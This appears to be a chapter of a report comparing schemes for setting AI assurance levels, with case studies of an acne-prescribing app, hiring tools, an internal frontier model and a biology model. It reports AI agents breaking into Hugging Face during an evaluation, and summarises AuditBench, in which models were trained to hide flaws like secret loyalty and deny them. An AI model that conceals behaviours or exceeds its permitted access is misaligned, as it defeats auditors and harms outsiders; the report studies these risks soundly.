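Under the highest-demand rule, an organisation works out what each grade would require on its own and adopts the strictest requirement. US federal agencies have long used a version of this rule for information security. An agency rates the potential impact of a security failure as low, moderate or high for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *3.1 selecting security control baselines*, an online copy of NIST guidance, explains that the highest of the three ratings, the "high water mark", sets the impact level of the whole system. That level determines the agency's starting set of security controls. An emergency alert service that holds no secrets might still be rated high-impact because people need it to be available.

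The rule is attractive because a reassuring grade on one scale cannot offset a worrying grade on another. It also requires only the order of the levels, not the distances between them. But the scales must share a unit before their levels can be compared. To determine whether C4 is stricter than A2, for example, one must first decide how much assurance each level requires.

The rule can also require too much, as NIST found with its digital identity guidelines. These once used a single assurance level both for establishing who a person is and for confirming that the same person is logging in. An agency that wanted a strong login therefore also had to investigate its users' identities. According to NIST, this meant collecting and protecting sensitive information that the agency did not otherwise need. The new guidelines, announced in NIST's *Mic Drop*, replaced the single level with three separate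 ones.

The same problem would arise if a buyer of the hiring assistant set one assurance level for the whole system. The high-risk tier is a good reason to examine the fairness of the rankings closely, but a much weaker reason to put the same effort into the calendar function. Setting a separate requirement for each claim avoids most of this wasted effort.

The rule also does not account for how ratings add up. A system with one moderate rating receives the same requirement as a system with six, although six moderate problems may combine into a serious one.

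### Ceiling rules

ExxonMobil's scheme is a ceiling rule, in which an agent's capability grade caps its autonomy. *Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework* (2026), from the University of Regina in Canada, applies the idea to evidence, using a risk score to set the minimum evidence. The risk score starts from likelihood and impact and adjusts for matters such as legal obligations. The framework also scores traceability, which is how well people can reconstruct the data, model version and steps behind a result, and explainability, which is how faithful and understandable the explanations of the system's decisions are. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

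| Risk score | Minimum traceability | Minimum explainability | If the system meets both | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 0.80 | 0.75 | Deploy with continuous monitoring | Block |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Deploy with controls | Block |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Pilot or controlled rollout | Isolated testing |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Limited or internal use | Isolated testing |
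| Below 0.30 | – | – | Isolated research only | Isolated research only |

Suppose the hiring assistant has a risk score of 0.75, a traceability score of 0.90 and an explainability score of 0.55. The average of the two evidence scores is 0.725, which would meet the minimum of 0.70. Under the ceiling rule only the lower score counts, so the vendor must improve the assistant's explanations before deploying it. This is sensible if good records cannot make up for untrustworthy explanations.

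The second-to-last column is harder to defend. A critical-risk system with good evidence may go into full use, while a minimal-risk system stays in a research environment however good its evidence is. The framework also calculates an "Assurance Adequacy Score" by multiplying the risk score by the weaker evidence score. If that evidence score is 0.8 for two systems, the one with a risk score of 0.9 gets 0.72 and the one with a risk score of 0.4 gets 0.32, so the more dangerous system appears to have more adequate assurance. The deployment decision doesn't depend on this score, but a manager who saw only the score could easily misread it. The framework's five demonstrations, which cover intrusion detection, biometric access and credit scoring, are constructed scenarios, so they can't show whether its decisions prevent harm.

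A ceiling rule is also limited more generally because it sets a maximum, whereas an assurance requirement is a minimum. It may be best used to work backwards from the assurance available. An employer that can afford only limited assurance could keep the hiring assistant at A2. A frontier developer could similarly restrict a model whose risks require AAL-3 while no auditor is ready to work at that level.

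### Weighted scores

A weighted score can take in far more information than a small table. The Responsible AI Institute's scheme for AI agents looks like one at first. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions:

- autonomy, the scope of its decisions, its authority to act and its control over other agents
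- the number of systems it reaches, how many people a failure could affect, and whether its actions set off further actions
- how reversible its actions are and how long it remembers things
- the sensitivity of its data, the harm that could come from combining data, and the routes by which data can leave

The user also picks one of the five autonomy levels defined by Feng and colleagues, from L1 (the user directs everything) to L5 (the user only observes). The framework averages the twelve scores and assigns a tier:

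- Tier 1: every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5
- Tier 2: the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5; levels L3 and L4 can also lift a borderline agent into this tier
- Tier 3: any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at L5

The average never affects the result. If every dimension scores 1, the average is 1, which is below 1.5. A single 2 is enough for Tier 2, and a single 3 is enough for Tier 3, whatever the average. ARC is therefore a highest-demand rule, although it also reports an average. It counts autonomy twice, as a dimension and as a level, but under this rule the duplication rarely changes the tier.

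Liu and colleagues chose this design because, they argue, no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. Their example is a decision-support tool that averages only 1.42 but reaches Tier 3 because it handles regulated data. The hiring assistant would probably reach Tier 3 too, because it processes applicants' personal data. Moving it from A4 to A2 would then leave its tier unchanged.

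With so many dimensions, most agents will score 3 on at least one. If each dimension had a one-in-five chance of scoring 3, independently of the others, about 93% of agents would be in Tier 3. Of the seven illustrative profiles that Liu and colleagues give, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that suggests code for a programmer to accept or ignore is in Tier 2. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this strictness may discourage useful tools, and reply that an early warning gives developers time to build in protections. But a tier that contains most agents does little to help decide which ones scarce auditors should examine first.

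The scoring is also uncertain. The rubric assigns a 3 for authority to execute full transactions, but the profile for agents that make purchases and payments gives them a 1 on that dimension. A score of 3 would move them from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Liu and colleagues accept that users may interpret the dimensions differently, and they report no study of whether reviewers agree on scores or whether agents in higher tiers cause more harm. Tier 3 controls include third-party validation, but the framework does not specify how thorough it must be. ARC can therefore be used to establish that an agent needs an outside check, but not what assurance level is required.

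The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that produces a weighted score. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data can contribute 55 points and questions about impact 52, while the single question about the type of decision contributes at most 8. Publishing the weights lets outsiders see what the government considers important and argue about it.

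Unfortunately, the tool requires a department that doesn't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. Suppose a benefits system would score 46 points with every answer known, which is 27% of the maximum and puts it at Level II. If unknown answers lower the score by five points, the system falls to 24% and Level I. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to check the questionnaire first and to stop until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. This is a good safeguard, but Level I systems don't need peer review, so no reviewer would see the mistake. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be safer and would give departments a reason to find the missing information.

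### Why multiplying grades misleads

Some schemes multiply grades instead of adding them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) calculates risk as criticality × autonomy × permission × impact. It recommends independent audits at least once a year for high-risk systems, so the risk score could determine whether a system is independently audited.

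Multiplying the grades can mislead because they are ordinal, meaning they show which level is higher but not by how much. A system with capability 4 and autonomy 1 has a product of 4, while one with capability 2 and autonomy 3 has a product of 6, so the second appears riskier. Relabelling capability level 4 as level 10 keeps the levels in the same order and changes neither system, but the products become 10 and 6, and the first now appears riskier.

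| System | Capability | Autonomy | Product | Product after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The first system now appears riskier, so the ranking depended on the arbitrary choice to call the fourth level "4". Adding the numbers has the same flaw. Both systems total 5 with the original labels, but after relabelling the first totals 11 and the second still 5.

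If one system is higher than another on both capability and autonomy, its product score will be higher under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. For example, a system with capability 4 and autonomy 3 will always score above one with capability 2 and autonomy 1. Multiplication adds nothing in this case, because the systems can be ranked without it. When one system is higher on capability and the other on autonomy, ranking them by product depends on an unstated judgement about which matters more. Multiplying is sound when the numbers measure real amounts, such as a probability and a loss in dollars.

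Counting capability twice makes the distortion worse. Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation gives an agent a higher autonomy level if it needs less help, so that level already includes capability. Suppose a new model raises an agent's capability from 2 to 4, and the evaluation also raises its autonomy from 2 to 4, although the employer still approves every action. The product of the two levels rises from 4 to 16. If the autonomy level had recorded only what the employer permits, the product would have risen to 8.

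The Cloud Security Alliance formula has this problem by definition, because it assesses impact "given the permissions and autonomy" that the customer has granted. Giving an agent more freedom can therefore raise two factors at once. In the published example, an agent that can change access policies in a live system has factors of 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54, but the score shown is 48. The text also describes a five-point scale, while the scoring table runs from 1 to 3.

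The same document sensibly recommends keeping the separate scores and the reasons for them, because two products with the same total can have very different risks. An assessor who keeps them usually doesn't need the total.

### Choosing by expected loss

With the expected-loss method, the buyer of an audit compares its price with the harm it is likely to prevent. Caputo and colleagues describe a similar approach for safeguards, which they call a risk budget. A company estimates the chance and size of a harm, and how far each safeguard would reduce it and at what cost. It then chooses a combination that brings the risk down to a level society accepts. The buyer can assess an audit in the same way, but an audit prevents harm only if it finds a problem that somebody then fixes.

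The value of an audit, after subtracting its price, is:

chance of a serious flaw × chance that the audit detects it × loss from the flaw − cost of the audit

In this example, a frontier developer has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw in its safeguards. An AAL-1 audit would detect the flaw 40% of the time, AAL-2 70% and AAL-3 90%. These probabilities are illustrative. The audits cost $0.45 million, $1 million and $3 million respectively, in line with the loose estimates by Brundage and colleagues, counting one year of AAL-3. The developer fixes every flaw an auditor finds, at no cost.

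AAL-1 prevents an expected 4% of the loss (10% × 40%). It is worth $0.45 million if the loss would exceed about $11 million ($0.45 million ÷ 0.04).

The right comparison for AAL-2 is with AAL-1. AAL-2 costs $0.55 million more and raises detection by 30 percentage points, which prevents another 3% of the loss, so it is worth the extra cost if the loss would exceed about $18 million. Comparing AAL-2 with no audit would give a threshold of about $14 million, but AAL-1 is better value for losses between $14 million and $18 million.

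AAL-3 costs another $2 million and prevents another 2% of the loss, so it is worth buying when the loss exceeds $100 million. The table shows the total expected cost (the price of the audit plus the expected loss from flaws it misses) in millions of dollars.

| Loss from a serious flaw | No audit | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 3.05 | No audit |
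| 15 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 3.15 | AAL-1 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 3.45 | 2.50 | 3.50 | AAL-2 |
| 200 | 20.00 | 12.45 | 7.00 | 5.00 | AAL-3 |

Unlike the other four methods, this one shows why a level is worth its price, and anyone who disagrees can point to the number they dispute. But the answer is sensitive to those numbers. If AAL-3 detected 75% of serious flaws instead of 90%, with everything else unchanged, its advantage over AAL-2 would shrink from 20 percentage points to 5, and the loss needed to justify its extra cost would rise from $100 million to $400 million. If it detected no more than AAL-2, no loss would justify the extra cost.

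The result also depends on whose losses the calculation includes. Suppose a flaw would cost the developer $8 million in fines and lost business, and cost other people $40 million. The developer would buy no audit if it counted only its own losses, but would buy an AAL-2 audit if it counted everyone's. An outside body should therefore set the loss figure, or at least check it, when the people at risk are not paying for the audit.

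The calculation leaves out the cost of repairs, the chance that a company declines to make them, and auditors' false alarms. It also leaves out problems that staff may fix because they expect an audit, which would make the audit more valuable than the formula suggests. For catastrophes, the loss is so large and the probability so uncertain that almost any level of assurance can appear worthwhile. Caputo and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead require some safeguards regardless of cost, such as protection against the theft of model weights. They think fixed requirements may work better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to weigh costs fairly. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI audits now.

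### Detection rates nobody has measured

Nobody has measured how often an audit at each AAL finds a serious flaw. To calculate a detection rate, a researcher has to know about the flaws that auditors missed as well as those they found. A missed flaw usually stays hidden until it causes harm, and severe harms are rare. Few audits have taken place, and companies redact much of the evidence outside researchers would need.

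Researchers can avoid the problem by planting flaws themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator examined each model, then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

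With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box method, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text.

White-box tools, which read or alter the model's internal activity, did worse than the best black-box tools. One white-box tool, meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the investigator, because the investigator sometimes hardly used the tool, mistook noise for a signal, or failed to draw the right conclusion. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their flawed behaviour from documents describing it, but it helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations.

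These figures should not go straight into the expected-loss formula. AuditBench tests an AI investigator on fairly small models, and a human team with months to work might use white-box access better. AAL-2 and AAL-3 auditors also read company records and interview staff, which could reveal problems that no test of the model would. The results do cast doubt on the assumption that detection always rises with access. They also suggest that no AAL will have a single detection rate, because an auditor may detect some kinds of flaw much better than others.

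Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. This could provide a rough detection rate for real companies. Suppose the first auditor finds ten serious flaws, the second finds eight, and four are on both lists. The first auditor found four of the second's eight, which suggests a detection rate of about 50%. The true rate would be lower if both auditors tended to miss the same flaws, as they might if the company had hidden them well.

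### A procedure for choosing the level

No single method is good enough by itself, so the following procedure uses both the highest-demand rule and the expected-loss calculation. The calculation helps identify where the rule requires too much assurance. The rule is still useful because it works without probabilities, while the calculation depends on guesses.

1. **State the claim.** For example: "The assistant's rankings do not put disabled candidates at a disadvantage." A vague claim such as "the assistant is safe" cannot be tested. Some claims also rule out certain levels immediately, as a claim about secret training runs rules out AAL-1 and AAL-2.
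2. **Fix the unit of assessment.** For the fairness claim, this is the deployment: a named version of the model, the vendor's instructions, the employer's settings and the group of applicants. An audit of the model's developer would not establish the claim.
3. **Apply the legal minimum.** For the hiring assistant in the EU, this is the vendor's own conformity assessment. Later steps can add to the legal minimum but cannot reduce it.
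4. **Apply the highest-demand rule to each claim.** Decide in advance how much assurance each grade demands for that claim, and take the strictest answer. For a vendor or an employer, limited and reasonable assurance are more natural levels than the AALs.
5. **Test the result by expected loss.** Compare the chosen level with the ones above and below it, using a range of probabilities.
6. **Record the reasons.** Include the separate grades, the assumptions and the name of whoever made the decision.

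For the fourth step, the employer might arrive at these entries, which are again illustrative:

| Claim | Capability C4 | Autonomy A2 | High-risk tier | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings do not disadvantage disabled candidates | Limited | Limited | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Recruiters notice bad rankings before acting on them | None | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| The assistant cannot reach the employer's other systems | Limited | None | None | Limited |

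If the employer let the assistant reject applicants by itself, the requirement for the first claim would stay the same, because it is already reasonable assurance. The second claim would no longer describe how applicants are rejected, and the employer would need a new claim about whether the automatic rejections are correct. A single overall level would not have shown that the claims needed to change.

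The fifth step is to decide whether reasonable assurance about fairness is worth the extra money. Suppose it costs $60,000 more than limited assurance and raises the chance of detecting a serious bias from 40% to 70%. If there is a 10% chance that the bias exists, the extra work adds a 3% chance of preventing the loss, so it is worth paying for if the loss would exceed $2 million. The loss should include the harm to rejected applicants as well as the employer's legal costs. A loss of that size is plausible for an employer that handles tens of thousands of applications a year, but not for a firm that hires three people a year, for which limited assurance may be enough.

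If the calculation gives a higher assurance level than the rule, the organisation should normally accept the higher level. If it gives a lower level, the organisation should reduce the requirement only if the lower level is still the better choice under pessimistic assumptions about the flaw and the loss. Lowering the requirement needs stronger justification because the detection rates are guesses and the person doing the calculation often has a reason to want a cheaper audit.

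The record matters most when someone has reduced a requirement. It should show which grade led to the higher level, which assumptions justified the reduction and who accepted the remaining risk. It should also mark any questions that nobody could answer, so that a later reviewer can tell whether a low grade was based on evidence or on missing information.

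## Five cases in which the schemes agree or conflict

Capability, autonomy and legal risk sometimes call for the same amount of assurance, and sometimes one grade is high while the others are low. The five cases below include both. The Utah prescribing app is a real product, and the other systems are invented, but the laws, studies and incidents discussed with them are real. All the C and A grades are assumed, and the last row of each table comes from applying the six-step procedure to them.

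### An app that prescribes acne treatment

In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah of an app that prescribes acne treatment without a doctor's visit. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history, and the app calculates a severity score. The app treats only mild to moderate acne and refers harder cases to a doctor. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) adds that it prescribes only treatments applied to the skin and must choose from a preapproved set.

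Physicians reduce their oversight in three stages. They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the app sends it. For patients 101 to 500, they review the app's decisions daily, after the fact. After that, they check a weekly sample.

| Scale | Acne app | Real or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | C3: completes a defined task | Real description, assumed grade |
| Autonomy | A3 for the first 100 patients, A4 afterwards | Real stages, assumed grades |
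| Risk tier | None in Utah; probably high-risk if sold in the EU | EU sale assumed |
| Checking the law requires | Physician review under an agreement with the state | Real |
| Suggested assurance | Limited before A4; reasonable before the weekly samples | Assumed |

The schemes largely agree about this app. It can do little beyond one task, and a wrong cream usually does limited harm that ends when the patient stops using it. Under every scheme, it makes sense to supervise the app closely at first and less closely once there is evidence that it works.

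The number of patients at each stage limits how much evidence it can provide. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients, the limit would be about 0.6%. Among 10,000 later patients, that would mean up to 300 bad prescriptions at the first rate and up to 60 at the second. The counts are slightly uncertain because ASCO AI in Oncology counts patients and Sunil counts prescriptions. The difference matters because five refills of the same cream for one patient are not five independent tests.

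The calculation also depends on what counts as a failure. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of treating 100 patients without a disagreement would be under 2%. A record of no failures is therefore plausible only if "failure" means something worse, such as a prescription that harms the patient. If disagreements did count, four in 100 patients would raise the limit from 3% to about 9%, and 20 in 500 would raise it from 0.6% to about 6%.

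The app's autonomy depends on evidence only if bad results would delay the next stage. Neither news account mentions an error rate at which the rollout would stop. If reaching the 100th patient were enough by itself, the app would gain autonomy regardless of its performance.

The weekly sample may become the weakest part of the arrangement. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), so the number of users could grow quickly. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions a week, six of them bad, and physicians checked 20 at random, they would find a bad one in only about one week in nine.

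The reviewers are not fully independent either, because Nolla's chief medical adviser belongs to the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. For reasonable assurance, an outside dermatologist could choose treatments for a random sample of patients without seeing the app's choices, then compare the two. The contract, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), already allows something like this. It lets Nolla share data for statistical validation with auditors vetted by the state, provided that individual patient records are de-identified. It also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service, and states that it is not an endorsement.

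The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions. It complained that the state had not consulted it and recommended suspending the programme immediately. The board warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A reviewer who looks at one renewal at a time could easily miss this harm, because each renewal may look reasonable by itself. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the system must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician. Nolla worked with the medical board before the acne pilot launched.

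Two disagreements remain. Under the ExxonMobil table, a C3 system may have at most A3, so the app could never prescribe without prior approval. That limit again seems too strict for a narrow job.

The schemes also differ on when the evidence has to exist. Utah gathers much of it from patients during the pilot. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices in the EU need a notified body's assessment and therefore count as high-risk. If the app were among them, an outside body would have to assess it before the first sale. US federal law might also require a review in advance. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state can waive only its own rules, and asks whether the app is a medical device that needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration.

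### A conventional CV-ranking tool

Suppose a vendor sells a recruitment product much simpler than the hiring assistant. It scores each CV using a statistical formula with 40 weights, fitted to an employer's past hiring decisions. It can't hold a conversation, plan or operate other software.

| Scale | CV-ranking tool | Real or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | C2: supports a decision but plans nothing | Assumed |
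| Autonomy | A2: recruiters decide whom to invite | Assumed |
| Risk tier | High-risk in the EU | Real rule, assumed product |
| Checking the law requires | The vendor's own conformity assessment | Real |
| Suggested assurance | Reasonable, for the fairness claim | Assumed |

In this case the legal tier is high although the capability level is low, because the Act makes no exception for simple technology. If the tool wrongly rules out 1% of 50,000 applicants, 500 people lose a chance at a job. That harm would be no greater if the most capable model available replaced the formula.

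The tool must still count as an AI system. The Act's definition, in the amended text marked up by Osborne Clarke, requires a system to infer from its input how to produce its output. A formula fitted to past decisions probably qualifies, but a filter that a person wrote to reject any CV without a driving licence probably doesn't, even though it could exclude just as many disabled applicants.

Low capability reduces the effort of assurance more than the need for it. An assessor can read all 40 of the formula's weights and might notice that a gap in employment lowers an applicant's score by five points, which could penalise people who have been ill. The assessor can also rerun every application from the past year with the gaps removed. This would show exactly how the gaps affected that year's rankings, with no sampling error. The formula also can't detect when it is being tested.

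In the earlier example, moving from limited to reasonable assurance cost $60,000 and was worth paying for if a serious bias would cause a loss of more than $2 million. If the same move cost only $20,000 for the simpler tool, and nothing else changed, it would be worth paying for if the loss would be more than about $670,000. An employer could therefore justify deeper checking of the simple tool than of a sophisticated one that does the same job.

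The Act requires the vendor to test a high-risk system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but the vendor chooses them. The vendor might require the tool to reproduce 90% of recruiters' past choices, a test that a tool that had learned the recruiters' prejudices could easily pass. An outside assessor should therefore examine the choice of metric as well as the score.

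The vendor must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as an employer that automatically rejects everyone outside the top 50. But this duty applies only to systems already classified as high-risk, and that classification depends mainly on intended purpose. A developer whose system has a harmless intended purpose may therefore have no duty to consider misuse.

### A frontier model that only its developer uses

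Suppose a developer has a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra and keeps it inside the company. Staff use agents built on the model to write code, run experiments and help design the next model.

| Scale | Internal model | Real or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Critical cyber ability; C5 | Assumed |
| Autonomy | A4: agents run experiments within set limits | Assumed |
| Risk tier | Unsettled in the EU; California covers internal use | Real |
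| Checking the law requires | No independent audit in California; unsettled in the EU | Real |
| Suggested assurance | AAL-2 for its controls; AAL-3 for a claim that no other such model exists | Assumed |

Internal use can last a long time. The legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that a company might use a model internally and never release it. Internal agents can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to METR's August investigation.

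Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. The answer depends partly on whether the law is being applied to a system or a model. The Act covers providers that put a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union" for its intended purpose. An agent that the developer's staff use in Dublin could fit that description. For general-purpose models, the Act refers to placing them on the EU market, which means supplying them in the course of a commercial activity. That wording is harder to apply to a model used only inside the company.

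Two exemptions might also apply. One covers systems and models that a developer has built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that only runs experiments has a better claim to this exemption than one that also drafts contracts. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so it depends on the disputed meaning of "put into service", as the rule for systems does. If everyday internal use counts as putting an agent into service, this exemption ends when that use begins. If it doesn't, the exemption could continue for years while thousands of employees rely on the agent.

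Even if the Act does cover internal systems, most of its high-risk duties depend on what a system is used for. Annex III lists screening job applicants but not AI research. A company could therefore face heavier duties when it uses a model internally to screen applicants than when it uses the same model to help build its successor.

California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly by requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

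Developers' own capability thresholds fit this case best, because they can apply before a sale. But the developer again assesses itself, and here there is no customer to ask for an outside opinion.

An outside auditor can fill some of this gap. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover internal deployment, which auditors may otherwise know nothing about. AAL-2 auditors could test the controls on a named internal model and interview the people who run it, but they could not rule out that the company had a similar, undisclosed model.

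Ruling that out requires AAL-3. Until auditors can work at that level, the developer could require a person to approve consequential actions. This would slow its research, so a competitive developer might resist unless its rivals accepted the same limit.

### One model as a coding assistant and an infrastructure agent

Suppose a software company uses the same commercial model in two ways. As a coding assistant, the model proposes changes to a program, and an engineer approves each one. It also runs the company's servers at night as an infrastructure agent, installing updates and deleting files it classifies as unnecessary, without anyone approving its individual actions.

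| Scale | Coding assistant | Infrastructure agent | Real or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | C4 | C4 | Assumed |
| Autonomy | A3 | A4 | Assumed |
| Risk tier | Probably outside the EU's high-risk list | Probably outside it, for an ordinary company's servers | Real rules, assumed uses |
| Checking the law requires | No conformity assessment | No conformity assessment | Real |
| Suggested assurance | Limited | Reasonable | Assumed |

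Both deployments have the same capability level and legal tier, so neither scheme can be used to decide which deployment needs more checking. The infrastructure agent's legal tier might change if it served as a safety component of an electricity network, because critical infrastructure is on the EU's list of high-risk uses. When the agent manages an online shop's servers, the difference in assurance has to be based on the autonomy level and the possible harm.

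ARC, the classification framework by Liu and colleagues, does separate the two deployments. The scores below are assumptions based on the framework's descriptions of low (1), medium (2) and high (3) risk.

| Dimension | Coding assistant | Infrastructure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1: a person approves every action | 3: nobody supervises in real time |
| Authority to act | 2: creates and edits code | 3: carries out whole operations |
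| Reach of a failure | 2: one team | 3: all customers |
| Reversibility | 1: engineers can restore the old code | 3: deleted data may be gone |
| Further effects | 1: separate changes | 3: a continuous loop of actions |

If the assistant scores no more than 2 on the remaining dimensions, it is in Tier 2, while the infrastructure agent is in Tier 3. But long-term memory scores 3, so letting the assistant remember the project from month to month would put both deployments in Tier 3. This comparison leaves out Liu and colleagues' extra questions for coding assistants.

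Requiring engineers to approve the assistant's changes is valuable only if they catch mistakes. Suppose the assistant and the unsupervised agent each make 10,000 changes a year, one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and each bad change that takes effect costs $50,000. The agent would cause ten failures, costing $500,000. If the engineers caught eight of the assistant's ten bad changes, its failures would cost $100,000. If they caught only two, the failures would cost $400,000, and the assistant would need nearly as much checking as the agent.

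A controlled study by Perry and others, cited by Liu and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt the engineers' judgment. Developers with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code, yet believed it was more secure. Planting errors among the changes, as in the recruiter's queue, would show how many bad changes the engineers miss.

The company might also connect the two deployments, so that the infrastructure agent automatically installs any code an engineer has approved. Liu and colleagues give a multi-agent system the highest tier of any agent in it, so the combination would be in Tier 3. That seems right, because one careless approval could now change every server within minutes. Assessing the deployments separately would miss this risk unless somebody also examined the connection.

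Human approval does not protect against misuse when the person giving it is the attacker. Liu and colleagues describe an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code into attacking about 30 targets. The agent did about 80% to 90% of the work. More approval steps would have given the attackers better control of the agent without making the victims safer. An autonomy level can therefore help predict accidents in the software company, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a malicious customer could do with the same model.

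### A specialised biology model

Suppose a university laboratory trains a model on genetic sequences to help scientists design proteins. The model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. That is less than 1% of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk and less than 0.1% of California's. The laboratory plans to publish the weights. Nobody has yet tested whether the model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

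| Scale | Biology model | Real or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | C1 in general; possibly dangerous in biology | Assumed |
| Autonomy | A1: a scientist starts each task | Assumed |
| Risk tier | Probably none under the AI Act | Real rules, assumed model |
| Checking the law requires | Probably none under the AI Act | Real |
| Suggested assurance | Reasonable, for one claim about dangerous biology, before release | Assumed |

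This model looks safe on every general measure. It also falls outside Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI, so the AALs don't strictly apply to it. Someone commissioning an assessment would have to use limited or reasonable assurance instead, or adapt the AAL methods.

This model's capability is low on the C scale, which measures how much of a task a system can plan and complete, because the model only responds to requests. Its capability may be high against a threshold like OpenAI's High level for biology, which depends on how much the model helps a person cause harm. But OpenAI's policy covers only OpenAI's models, and a university laboratory may have no such policy.

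The AI Act might not cover the model. The model may be too specialised to count as general-purpose, and protein design is not a listed high-risk use. The research exemption might also apply if the laboratory built and used the model solely for scientific research. The Act also exempts many AI systems released under open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency duties. If the Act does not cover the model, the duty to plan for foreseeable misuse would not apply, although misuse is the main danger.

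A1 is also misleading here. It normally implies that a person can correct the system's errors, but in the worst case that person wants the dangerous result. Human control would then help them cause harm, as in the espionage campaign.

An assessment is most valuable before the laboratory publishes the model's weights. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model gives serious help to an attacker, the expected loss in that case is $1 billion, and an assessment would detect the problem 60% of the time. If the laboratory withheld the model whenever an assessment found the problem, the assessment would prevent an expected loss of $12 million. After publication, the laboratory couldn't recall the copies, so the same finding would prevent much less. These numbers are guesses, but the effect of timing doesn't depend on them.

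If the laboratory cannot afford a long assessment, it could start with a short test of the abilities that most worry biosecurity experts, and pay for deeper work if the result is worrying or unclear. A clean result from a short test would still be weak evidence. The separate risk thresholds that Brundage and colleagues suggest seem to offer a regulator a practical remedy.

### Where the schemes agree and conflict

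| Question | Position of the schemes | Cases that show it |
|---|---|---|
| Does more severe harm call for stricter treatment? | They agree, but they count different harms | The acne app's limited harm helps justify early autonomy |
| Does human intervention reduce risk? | They agree on its value for accidents, though it doesn't lower an EU tier | Coding assistant and infrastructure agent |
| What should people assess? | They conflict: a model, a deployment, a product or a company | Internal model; one model in two deployments |
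| Does the grade depend on intended use or possible misuse? | They conflict: EU tiers for systems start from intended use, and dangerous-capability thresholds from what a model could help someone do | CV-ranking tool; biology model |
| Does higher risk bring an outside check? | They conflict: some rules require one, and others leave the checking to the company | EU medical devices; CV-ranking tool; internal model |

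The disagreement about outside checks affects assurance most directly. Someone who knows only that a system is "high-risk" can't tell whether anyone independent has examined it. The internal model could do far more damage than a medical device or a CV-ranking tool, yet the law may not require an outside check of it.

### Why the schemes might reasonably differ

The best argument for these differences is that each scheme serves a different decision. A vendor has to know its legal duties before it sells a product, so a legislator needs categories based on facts the vendor can establish by then. Intended purpose suits this better than autonomy, because the customer controls autonomy. A developer deciding how well to guard its model weights needs to know what a thief could do with them, whatever the product is for. An employer deciding whether to require approvals needs to know about its own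 deployment.

A single combined grade would serve all of these people badly. The CV-ranking tool and the biology model both raise a serious concern and have low general capability, so they might receive the same middling grade. But the CV-ranking tool needs an expert in employment discrimination and the biology model needs a biosecurity expert, so the people commissioning the work would still need the separate grades to know whom to hire.

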